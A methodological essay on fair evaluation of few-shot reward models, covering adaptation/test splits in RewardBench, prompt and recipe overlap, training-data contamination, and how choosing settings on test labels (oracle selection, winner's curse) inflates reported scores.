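The results still support the claim that Activation RMs make good use of a small label budget. On Qwen they beat the eight-example judge, SAV and LoRA on RewardBench overall, and they beat SAV on every PreferenceHack split. The margins are a few points, and the LoRA and SAV figures need correcting or explaining before anyone relies on them. The results also support the claim of rapid adaptation, but only in a narrow sense. With 80 examples, Qwen's score on the length split rises from 1.41 to 78.37, although reversing its verdicts would have raised the score further with only five examples.

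The claim to surpass GPT-4o is true of the two systems as tested, but they had different information, so the result doesn't establish that the method is better. On the length split, GPT-4o would win easily if a handful of labels were used to reverse its judgments. On the other five splits, Qwen still leads by about 4 to 20 points after reversal, but reversal is a crude way to use the labels. A fair test would give GPT-4o the same 80 examples per split to use in the prompt, in a written instruction derived from them, or for fine-tuning if OpenAI's interface allows it.

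The multimodal comparison needs a rerun for a different reason. Chai and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 55.43 on Multimodal RewardBench, more than ten points below zero-shot Qwen and not far above chance. The best judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72%. GPT-4o may be that much worse, but it is more likely that the scoring counted refusals or unreadable replies as errors. The same problem could have lowered its scores on PreferenceHack's image splits, where it would also limit what reversal can recover.

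## Separating adaptation examples from test examples

RewardBench has no training split, so any adaptation examples drawn from it must be removed from the test set. Chai and colleagues used the first 130 items of each section for adaptation. This keeps the two sets separate but does not make them independent, because items on opposite sides of the split can still share a programming problem or the same pair of answer writers. Removing a block of items can also make the remaining test easier or harder.

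### The first 130 items are not a random sample

Lambert and colleagues assembled the four main sections from 23 subsets, each with its own source and difficulty. If the file lists one subset after another, the first 130 items of a section come from only one or two of them. The table assumes that the rows follow the order in which the paper lists the subsets, which an evaluator should check against the file.

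| Section | First 130 items | Left for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 AlpacaEval Easy, 30 AlpacaEval Length | 228 items, none from AlpacaEval Easy |
| Chat Hard | 37 MT-Bench Hard, 93 LLMBar Natural | 326 items, 319 of them adversarial |
| Safety | 130 dangerous or offensive requests | 610 items, including 250 harmless requests |
| Reasoning | 130 mathematics pairs | 317 mathematics pairs, 984 code pairs |

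In this order, the Safety examples contain no harmless requests. The rule "prefer the refusal" fits all 130 examples but would get only 59% of the remaining items right. The Reasoning examples contain no code, although code makes up three quarters of the Reasoning test.

Removing these items also changes the scores of models that use no labels. The scores that Lambert and colleagues published for each Chat Hard subset are enough to work out by how much:

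| Model | All 456 items | Without the first 130 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 57.2 | 43.7 |

(The right column assumes that the seven LLMBar Natural items left in the test are typical of their subset. They can move a score by about two points at most.)

Starling loses 13.5 points and Qwen loses none, because Starling does well on ordinary chat questions and badly on the adversarial ones. ArmoRM's lead over Qwen shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.8. So an adapted method's score on the items left after removing the adaptation examples is not comparable with another model's published score on the whole benchmark. The evaluator has to rescore every method, including those that used no labels, on the same remaining items. Drawing the adaptation examples at random from each subset, in proportion to its size, keeps the test mix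 close to the original.

### One coding problem in six languages

Drawing adaptation examples at random creates a different problem in the code subsets. RewardBench has 164 code pairs in each of six programming languages, all from HumanEvalPack, which translates one set of 164 Python problems into five other languages. The 984 code pairs therefore cover only 164 problems. A labelled Python pair identifies a correct solution, and much of what a method learns from it carries over to the Rust version of the same problem.

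If the evaluator draws a fraction f of the items at random, the chance that a code item in the test has at least one of its five translations among the adaptation examples is about

$$1-(1-f)^5$$

Drawing 130 of the 1,431 Reasoning items gives f ≈ 0.09 and a chance of 38%. The chance is about 4% with 12 examples and 97% with half of the items. A grouped split instead assigns whole problems to either adaptation or testing. For each problem assigned to adaptation, the evaluator can use all six versions, or use one and discard the other five.

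| How the code examples are drawn | Code examples | Distinct problems among them | Code items left for the test | Test items with a translation among the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from Reasoning | about 89 | about 71 | about 895 | about 340 |
| By problem, all six versions | 90 | 15 | 894 | 0 |
| By problem, one version each | 90 | 90 | 444 | 0 |

Adapting on all six versions of each problem keeps the test large, but the method then learns from only 15 problems. It could learn from 90 problems with one version of each, but that would halve the code test. The second option is practical when the label budget is small. Using one version each of 12 problems would remove 72 items from the test, of which 12 would be used for adaptation and 60 discarded.

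Suppose a method gets 70% of unfamiliar coding problems right, and 90% of those that appear in another language among its adaptation examples. With a random split and 130 examples, 38% of test items would have such a translation, so measured accuracy would be 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 90 = 77.6%. With a split by problem, it would be 70%. Anyone with results from a random split can check for this effect without rerunning the evaluation by computing accuracy separately for test items with and without a translation among the examples. Doing the same for zero-shot models would show whether the items with translations happen to be easier.

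Prompts also repeat outside the code subsets. The three MT-Bench subsets contain 105 items, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so at least 25 items reuse a question. Two of these subsets belong to Chat and the third to Chat Hard, so splitting each section separately can still put the same question in both the adaptation and test sets. The AlpacaEval subsets may also share prompts. The safest approach is to group items by prompt across the whole benchmark before drawing any examples.

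### Four kinds of overlap

| Overlap | What the two sides share | Example in RewardBench | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | the prompt and both answers | a test pair that is also an adaptation example | a split by item |
| Prompt | the prompt or problem, with other answers | one coding problem in Python and in Rust | a grouped split |
| Recipe | the way the builders produced right and wrong answers | human solutions against a model's solutions | holding out whole subsets, or new answers |
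| Distribution only | the kind of task and the standard for a good answer | new mathematics problems, with right and wrong solutions by the same writers | nothing, short of changing the task |

Few-shot adaptation is supposed to exploit familiarity with the task. This familiarity can still make a comparison unfair when only one method has it, even if the adaptation and test sets share no items, and a later section covers that problem. Recipe overlap is harder to deal with because a method can benefit from it without learning anything about the task.

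In many RewardBench subsets, the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred answer in AlpacaEval Easy, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. In the two subsets of dangerous and offensive requests, the refusals come from GPT-3.5 and the harmful answers from an uncensored version of Mistral 7B. For harmless XSTest requests that no model refused, Lambert and colleagues inserted a stock refusal as the wrong answer. They also chose pairs in which the preferred answer is of similar length or shorter, so that reward models that favor long answers would gain no advantage, but this makes shortness a clue to the preferred answer. The code pairs contain far fewer such clues, since the correct and buggy versions often differ by only a token or two.

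Splitting by item removes none of this, because items in a subset share a recipe and appear on both sides of the split. Drawing adaptation examples proportionally from every subset preserves the test mix, but it also guarantees that every recipe appears among those examples.

The mathematics pairs, with their shorter human solutions and wrong ones by GPT-4, show how much a recipe can matter. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a related warning from the makers of RewardMATH, another benchmark, that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. Lambert and colleagues' scores for three models suggest that this difference in style has a large effect:

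| Model | Mathematics pairs | Code pairs, lowest to highest language |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model, 1.4 billion parameters | 95.1 | 48.8 to 68.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 67.3 | 96.0 to 99.4 |
| Beaver-7B reward model | 8.7 | 54.3 to 67.1 |

A model with 1.4 billion parameters is unlikely to check mathematics far better than GPT-4 Turbo, and the smaller model's code scores suggest that it isn't unusually good at reasoning. A model that knows no mathematics should score about 50%, so Beaver's 8.7% means that it responds strongly to something that marks the wrong answers. Reversing its verdicts would give 91.3%, and the few labels needed for that could come from examples that don't overlap with the test set.

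Two checks can expose a method that has learned the recipe. One is to train a simple classifier on the same adaptation examples but show it only the answers, without the prompts. If it does nearly as well as the method, the labels may have taught little about matching answers to prompts. (The check is less decisive in mathematics, because a wrong step can be visible without the question.)

The other check is to hold out whole subsets. In Safety, for instance, an evaluator could adapt on the dangerous requests, the offensive requests and Do Not Answer, and test on XSTest. The refusal is the correct choice for all 336 items in the first three subsets, but for only 154 of the 404 XSTest items. A method that learned "prefer the refusal" would score 100% on the adaptation subsets and 38% on XSTest. Some loss is normal when the test comes from a new source, so the useful comparison is with the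 same method's XSTest score before adaptation. If adaptation lowers that score, the method learned something from the labels that does not transfer.

### Undeclared overlap in reward model training data

The evaluator controls the split but usually not the reward models' training data. In 2024, several of the top reward models on RewardBench were found to have trained on prompts that also appear in the benchmark. RewardBench's lead author, Nathan Lambert, described the problem in a note under his GitHub user name (natolambert, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*). The overlapping prompts were in the Skywork preference data, a set of about 80,000 pairs, and came mainly from a part called Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty chat template. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, so that the model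 reproduced them. If so, a developer could contaminate a training set without using the benchmark directly.

Lambert's script flagged a match whenever two prompts shared at least seven consecutive words. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, between a fifth and a quarter of the benchmark. These prompts included 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts and 44 to 53 of the 164 code prompts in each language.

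*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the developers' own paper, reports that 5,402 training prompts in the original data matched RewardBench. Version 0.2 dropped the 4,957 matching pairs in Magpie Ultra but left 445 matching prompts elsewhere in the data. Those 445 still match 460 RewardBench prompts, so the label "decontaminated" overstates the cleaning, which removed 92% of the matching training pairs but eliminated matches for only 32% of the affected benchmark prompts. Liu and colleagues also counted 800 matched RewardBench prompts for Preference 700K and 381 for Nectar, two widely used preference datasets.

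With the cleaned version 0.2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu and colleagues point out that removing real contamination would normally lower scores, and suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences.

These small increases don't show that the overlap was harmless. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, Lambert estimated that details of how the model runs, such as the batch size, cause an error of 1 to 3% in most such accuracy scores. Liu and colleagues also report using a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training, but don't mention doing so for the first. Better evidence comes from another run, in which they removed every pair with a matching prompt and got virtually identical results.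 Comparing matched with unmatched benchmark prompts before and after the cleaning would be a more sensitive test than comparing overall scores.

The effect is probably small because the script compared only prompts. The Skywork pairs have different answers, written by Llama and labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. This is prompt overlap as defined above, which can occur without any RewardBench labels leaking. Some matches may also be stock phrases, since unrelated mathematics questions can easily share seven consecutive words. In a few-shot comparison, prompt overlap can also put the adapted method at a disadvantage, because the supposedly zero-shot baseline may have trained on the test prompts.

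Matching runs of words also misses a lot. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that paraphrases get past such a filter, and multiple-choice questions with shuffled options can too. Wang instead looked for signs of overlap in the scores. In the knowledge part of JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, prompts ask the model to repeat its final letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct. Four of the five Skywork models tested lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, the version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with the most training data, lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5 to 66.9, below a version trained on less data.

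With only 154 items, a drop of 13.6 points is a net loss of 21 correct answers, compared with seven to nine for the others. The model seems to rely more on the format, but it could have learned this from other data with the same instruction. Wang calls contamination possible but not definite, and outsiders can't confirm or rule it out because Skywork did not release the training data. The test is still worth copying because it doesn't require access to training data. An evaluator could also use it on an adapted method by removing an irrelevant pattern from the test answers and comparing the drop in score with that of the unadapted model.

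### How RewardBench 2 chose its prompts

The unreleased questions in RewardBench 2 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users consented to share. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark's prompts with twenty widely used evaluations of language models and made sure none overlapped. Manual checks and further filtering then reduced about 3,000 candidates to the final 1,865.

The comparison with twenty evaluations solves a different problem from the Skywork one. It keeps the test of a reward model separate from the tests that developers later run on the language model trained with it. Most of RewardBench 2's prompts were unreleased, which helps protect it from overlap with reward model training data, but that protection has weakened since the benchmark came out in June 2025. It also never covered the 450 Safety prompts, which draw on CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when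 a model should decline a request.

In some domains, the way an answer was produced can still reveal its label. The link is fixed in Focus, where the right answer is a response to the real prompt and the three wrong ones are responses to a slightly rewritten prompt. Mathematics has no fixed link, because models answered normally and majority voting followed by manual checks decided which answers were right. Factuality mixes normal answers with answers from models told to make subtle errors, but two language models judged every answer, and the label depends on their agreement.

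Safety looks like the weakest domain for few-shot comparisons. Malik and colleagues describe each item as one noncompliant response and three compliant ones, with only one of the four correct. If so, always choosing the response that declines would get almost every item right, compared with 66% in the original RewardBench. A method could learn this rule from a few labels. Top models already score around 90 or higher on safety without labels, so the possible gain is limited, but readers could easily mistake it for better judgement about safety.

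### Remedies and their costs

A grouped split is the cheapest repair, since it needs no new data. For RewardBench it would go like this:

1. Record each item's subset, its prompt or underlying problem, and the writers of its answers.
2. Put all items with the same prompt or problem into one group, across sections as well as within them.
3. Draw whole groups at random, in numbers that keep the mix of subsets close to the original.
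4. Score every method on the remaining items, with the benchmark's own weighting of mathematics and code.
5. Publish the identifiers of the adaptation items, the test items and any discarded items.

For 130 Reasoning examples, the evaluator could take 15 coding problems, each in all six languages, and 40 mathematics pairs, which leaves 894 code pairs and 407 mathematics pairs for the test. The adaptation examples would then be less varied. A grouped split also doesn't address the recipe, so the evaluator needs to report one of the two recipe checks with the results.

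Labelled examples can also come from another source that applies the same standard. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* contain 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all labelled correct or incorrect. The same four models wrote the right and the wrong answers, so knowing which model wrote an answer helps much less in predicting its label than it does in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. An evaluator could build training pairs from this set and keep all of RewardBench for the test, so the method would use no RewardBench labels. The evaluator would first need to check for shared questions, since both collections draw on the MATH dataset. A larger problem is that this test measures something different. A method made to learn a particular user's or benchmark's standard from a few examples may gain little from labels that come from elsewhere, and a poor result would not mean that it adapts badly.

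Benchmark builders could publish an official adaptation set. PreferenceHack does this with 80 examples per split, so everyone who uses them can compare scores directly. But a single fixed set may happen to suit one method, and over time developers will tune their methods to it. Publishing several official sets, each with its own groups, would show how much the choice of examples matters, but it would leave fewer items for testing. RewardBench's Chat section has 358 items, so two sets of 130 would leave only 98.

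Writing new test items is the most thorough way to deal with item and prompt overlap, and the most expensive. It solves the recipe problem only if the builders also change how the items are constructed. RewardMATH tried to do this for mathematics. *AceMath* reports that RewardMATH replaced the human solutions with GPT-4 rewrites and compared each with nine wrong solutions written by models. Most reward models scored around 30% or lower, while strong ones scored more than 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

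Much of that drop comes from the format. A reward model that wins each comparison with probability 0.875 would beat all nine wrong answers only 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoids this by pairing each right answer with one randomly chosen wrong answer, so random guessing again scores 50%. RewardMATH's right answers are also still all written by GPT-4, and a few labeled examples could reveal this pattern to a reward model. Having the same models write both the right and the wrong answers would be better.

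New items also lose their value once they are public. Wang proposes keeping some benchmarks' test data closed so that developers cannot train on it. The host would then have to release separate adaptation examples and run every method itself, including those that need access to a model's activations. Outsiders could no longer check the test items for repeated prompts or telltale differences between writers, so the host would have to do that too and publish the results.

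## Choosing settings without using test labels

A careful split keeps test items out of the examples a method learns from, but a developer can still use benchmark labels to choose a judge prompt, the layer to steer, the learning rate or when to stop training. Picking one of two settings takes one bit of information, and picking one of twenty takes at most 4.3 bits. Even a one-bit choice can change a score greatly. Reversing GPT-4o's verdicts on PreferenceHack's length split, instead of keeping them, would raise the score from 3.91% to about 96%.

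Choosing a setting by its score on test labels raises the reported score in two ways. The chosen setting may suit the benchmark better, in which case the gain also appears on new items from the same distribution. Chance also usually inflates its score on the items used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse, does not depend on any training and arises whenever researchers compare several options on the same labelled data and report the best score. Scoring the chosen setting on new items removes the inflation but leaves the real gain, which is still an unfair advantage over a method that had no labels to choose with.

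### Three selection rules in domain generalization

Researchers in domain generalization have documented this problem better than anyone else. In a typical task, they train an image classifier on photos, paintings and cartoons and test it on sketches. They have no labelled sketches to tune on, so it isn't obvious how they should choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that some papers simply left this out, so readers could not rule out that the test data had decided. They built a shared test framework called DomainBed and ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three selection rules:

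- **Training-domain validation.** The researcher holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts, and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** The researcher trains without one of the training domains, scores the result on that domain, and repeats this for each training domain. The setting with the best average wins, and the researcher retrains with it on all of them. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from each other.
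- **Oracle selection.** The researcher picks the setting with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each algorithm on each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks. They recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings, because the algorithm is incomplete without that. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. They allowed themselves 20 queries per algorithm, one for each setting. They trained every network for a fixed number of steps and used only the last checkpoint, so the queries could not be used to decide when to stop training.

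DomainBed reserves 20% of the test domain for selection. PACS, one of its seven datasets, has 3,929 sketches, so an oracle result on sketches uses about 786 labels, whether the researcher queries the accuracy once or twenty times.

### How oracle selection changed a ranking

The clearest case is Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours, where the task is to sort the digits into two classes. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time, because the builders added noise to the labels. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but in the third domain the same colour rule is right only 10% of the time.

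The table compares empirical risk minimization (ERM) and invariant risk minimization (IRM). ERM is ordinary training on all the training data together. IRM is meant to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every training domain. The figures come from the 2020 preprint that covers nine algorithms.

| | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, average of three domains | 52.0 | 58.5 |
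| IRM, average of three domains | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| ERM, flipped-colour domain | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM, flipped-colour domain | 10.1 | 65.2 |

The two algorithms score about the same with ordinary selection, but IRM leads by 11.7 points with oracle selection, and nearly all of that lead comes from the flipped-colour domain. DomainBed scores the selected model on the 80% of the test domain that wasn't used for selection, so the lead isn't due to luck on the selection items.

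Oracle selection helps IRM more than ERM because IRM had better candidates to choose from. IRM has a setting for how strongly it penalises features whose meaning changes between domains, and some values probably make the network rely on shape. In the two training domains, a network that uses colour gets about 85% right and one that uses shape gets 75%, so training-domain validation picks the colour network. Oracle selection picks the shape network because it does better on the test domain. ERM has no such penalty, and changing its learning rate or batch size does much less to stop it from using colour. In general, the gain from oracle selection is the test accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the ordinary rule picks. It is large when the candidates differ a lot on the test distribution and the ordinary rule ranks them badly.

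A paper that compared IRM under oracle selection with ERM under ordinary selection would report a lead of 18.2 points. Splitting this gap in the same way as before gives

$$70.2 - 52.0 = (70.2 - 58.5) + (58.5 - 52.0) = 11.7 + 6.5$$

so 6.5 points come from ERM's missing labels. Even the 11.7 points depend on which candidates ERM was allowed. There are only two classes, so reversing ERM's ordinary predictions in the flipped-colour domain would give 90.0% there. If "reverse the predictions" had been on ERM's list of settings, the oracle would have chosen it, and ERM's average would have been about 78.6, well above IRM's.

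One dataset can also decide an overall ranking. Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM leads IRM 67.0 to 66.0 under training-domain validation but trails 68.9 to 69.2 under oracle selection. Without Colored MNIST, ERM leads under oracle selection too, 70.7 to 69.0.

### Measuring the leak

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) measure leakage as test accuracy under oracle selection minus test accuracy under ordinary selection. They then require one setting to serve several test domains at once, reasoning that several domains are harder to fit than one.

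| Test domains | One at a time | Two at a time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Yu and colleagues report that leakage falls in every row, by 35% to 79%. Unlike DomainBed, they used the highest test accuracy itself as the oracle result, so these figures include luck as well as real gains. Averaging over more domains would reduce the luck in any case. Reward model developers can easily apply the same remedy by using one prompt, layer and learning rate for all sections of a benchmark instead of tuning each section separately. However, this can't remove a gain from a setting that suits every section, and the developer may already have narrowed the range of settings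 by looking at test results.

Yu and colleagues are also concerned about pretraining. Most domain generalization experiments start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and many test domains also consist of photos. On the dataset OfficeHome, training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% test accuracy, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the test accuracy therefore came from ImageNet pretraining, and it may be a poor measure of how well an algorithm generalizes from the training domains. When Yu and colleagues switched to networks pretrained without labels and used two test domains at a time on the larger datasets, the algorithm Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second.

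In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) addressed the same worry about CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, by trying to make it forget the image styles in DomainNet. Its accuracy on clipart fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, but its ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure removed more than the intended knowledge. The corresponding problem for reward models is the overlap described earlier between training data and benchmark prompts, and no rule for choosing settings can fix it.

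### Can better rules replace the oracle?

Some recent work still tunes on the test domain. *PEER pressure* (2025) says that its settings were tuned on the oracle test set, following earlier work, but also reports that its method still beats the baselines with other validation sets. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensor data, reports both kinds of selection but does not accept the oracle as a valid way to benchmark.

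Test data can also influence the choice of settings through ordinary research habits. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) include cases where a researcher looks at test images before choosing a setting, or picks a setting because published scores favour it. Their case study is RSC, whose developers compared four training variants on the PACS test domains, with averages from 79.94 to 82.91, and kept the best. Choosing a variant this way makes the original score weak evidence that a method is good, but it doesn't prove that the method is bad. RSC later came second in Yu and colleagues' stricter comparison.

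In recent work, rankings still depend on the selection rule. In one set-up in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a network called ResNet-SE-5 was 1.03 points below ERM when checkpoints were selected using the training domains, and 2.80 points above it with oracle selection. All the checkpoints came from the same training runs.

Several groups have looked for rules that come closer to the oracle without using test labels. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that if the test domain can be anything, no rule that sees only the training domains can always pick the best checkpoint. Unlabelled test data can help. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) used it to narrow the gap to the oracle from 9.3 points to 6.4, but such a rule makes the method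 transductive.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a more elaborate rule that uses only training domains. From the 16 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, it picks the one that does well and consistently when each training domain is left out in turn. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, froze it, and then tried it on 14 test domains from two new datasets. It beat ordinary validation by an average of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, but did worse in nine of the 14 domains. The rule might have seemed a success if Zaveri had stopped at the first two datasets, because designing a selection rule can itself use up test labels.

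Ordinary validation did fairly well in the same study. On the eight development tasks, the settings it selected scored on average 0.94 points below the best of 64. This gap slightly overstates the loss, because the best setting's measured score was partly due to luck. Colored MNIST is an extreme case that its builders designed to mislead ordinary validation. Reward model benchmarks with strong shortcuts may resemble Colored MNIST more than they resemble natural photos.

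### Few-shot prompts chosen with many labels

Language model researchers ran into the same problem when they began putting a few examples in a prompt for few-shot learning. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many of these results had used far more labels than the prompt contained, because developers had chosen the prompt's wording and other settings using large held-out sets. The paper called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the developer makes every choice using only the same few examples.

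CLIP is their most extreme example. Its developers reported strong zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but the published code indicated that they tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. Tuning the prompts alone added about five points.

Perez and colleagues tested prompt selection without the extra labels. They used nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples for choosing among them. One selection method, cross-validation, tested the model on each example in turn, with the other examples included in the prompt. The other, based on minimum description length, measured how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it.

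Both methods did slightly better than picking a prompt at random and 5 to 7 points worse than the best prompt. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. With the smaller models, using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt and scored it on the same test items, about 120 of them, so luck accounts for some of the 5 to 7 points. Luck can't explain why cross-validation was so close to random choice.

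Perez and colleagues also re-examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. With 32 training examples per task and 16 combinations of two settings, ADAPET averaged 77.2 with the best combination, 73.9 with a random one and 73.0 with the one that cross-validation chose. The published averages for two older methods, iPET and PET, were 76.8 and 74.1, so ADAPET's apparent improvement over them depended on its validation labels. But Perez and colleagues did not rerun the older methods under the same restriction, which might have lowered their scores too.

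The models in that study are long out of date, but the labels used to choose a prompt still count towards the total a method uses. If researchers used 500 labelled pairs to choose the wording of a judge's prompt, the method used more than eight labels, even if the prompt contains only eight examples.

### What automatic prompt search adds

Software now does much of this searching, and it can try many more candidates than a person would. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched 4,480 judge configurations, combining 80 prompts with seven models, four temperatures and whether or not to average over both answer orders. They scored all the configurations on a ninth of the human-labelled comparisons, then the best third on a third of the comparisons, and then the best ninth on all of them. The winners beat earlier judges on separate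 test datasets, so at least some of the gain from the search was real. The finished prompt need not contain any examples, so a reader would not guess from it that the search used human labels.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of such a gain is luck. Their language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 other items. In a preregistered study, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the other items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Two popular prompt optimizers also overstated their gains when given 16 validation items, GEPA by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2 by as much as 7.

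Holding out 64 items from the selection removed the bias on average, but a single estimate from 64 items was still off by about 6 points. None of these tasks involved judging preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge prompt.

### A worked example with twenty judge prompts

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled pairs from a benchmark and 20 judge prompts, and that in the long run every one of these prompts would get 75% of pairs right. On 100 pairs, each prompt's score has a standard error of

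$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 100} = 4.3 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts made independent errors, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 75 + 1.87 × 4.3 ≈ 83, even though it is no better than the others.

Real prompts do not make independent errors, because the same model judges the same pairs and a hard pair defeats most of the prompts. Only errors that differ between prompts can help one of them win. Let d be the share of pairs on which two prompts give different verdicts, and n the number of pairs. The expected inflation is then roughly

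$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With d = 15%, this is 1.87 × 2.74 = 5.1 points, so the winner would score about 80.1 on the pairs used to choose it.

| Labelled pairs used for the choice | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, prompts disagree on 15% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2,465 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The last row matches the size of the RewardBench test that Chai and colleagues used. Picking the top scorer among 20 equally good prompts on that whole test would inflate the score by about a point through luck alone, and some of the published leads discussed earlier are hardly larger. The inflation depends less on the number of candidates than on the number of pairs. Going from 20 candidates to 4,480 would not quite double it, since the factor rises from 1.87 to about 3.6, while using a quarter as many pairs would double it.

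Prompts usually do differ in quality, and then some of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang derive the split for candidates with correlated errors. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and e is the part of the standard error that differs between prompts, the expected amounts are

$$\text{real gain} = 1.87 \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} \qquad \text{inflation} = 1.87 \times \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

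With e = 2.74 as before and s = 2 points, the real gain is 2.2 points and the inflation is 4.1 points. The developer sees a score of 81.3 for a prompt whose true accuracy is about 77.2.

Suppose the developer's new method uses this prompt and the baseline uses a single typical prompt with 75% accuracy. If the methods are otherwise equally good, the new one appears to lead by 6.3 points. Scoring both on fresh test items would cut the expected lead to 2.2 points. To remove the rest, the baseline would need the same 100 pairs and its own 20 prompts to choose from.

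### Rules for reward models

There are three ways to choose settings for a few-shot reward model without using test labels. The cheapest is cross-validation on the adaptation examples, which needs no extra labels. With 100 labelled pairs, the developer divides them into five parts, adapts on four, scores each candidate setting on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The developer then adapts on all 100 pairs using the setting with the highest average score. Versions of the same coding problem or prompt must go into the same part, or the developer will favour settings that exploit the repetition. If the method uses labels to choose anything else, such as the attention heads in an Activation RM, the developer must repeat that choice in each round using only the four parts that are not held out.

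This works only when the difference between settings is large. If two settings give different results on 15% of pairs, the difference between their scores on 100 pairs has a standard error of 3.9 points. On 12 pairs, the standard error is 11 points, so a developer is better off using a default setting fixed in advance than choosing the one that scores highest.

A developer with so few examples can instead fix the settings on a different benchmark. Jia and colleagues did something similar when they refined OpenRS's instructions on about 2,000 pairs from outside RewardBench 2. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating language model judges, uses a configuration from earlier tuning work by default, so that users need not repeat the search for every new benchmark. The label budget for the test distribution is then zero, but a report should still name the other data, because a competing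 method may not have had it. The settings may also transfer badly, as Zaveri's results suggest. The developer also has to choose the other benchmark beforehand, because trying four and keeping the one whose settings do best on RewardBench 2 is oracle selection again. Perez and colleagues similarly warn that settings copied from earlier papers may have been tuned on the test benchmark.

The remaining option is to use labels from the test distribution and count all of them. A method that trains on 32 pairs and uses another 200 to choose its prompt has used 232 labeled pairs. Its baseline should get the same 232 pairs and be allowed to train on all of them, since Perez and colleagues argue that anyone who has a large validation set could also have used it for training. The baseline also needs a similar number of candidate settings, because a method that picks the best of 20 settings will tend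 to beat an equally good method that tries only one, even on fresh items.

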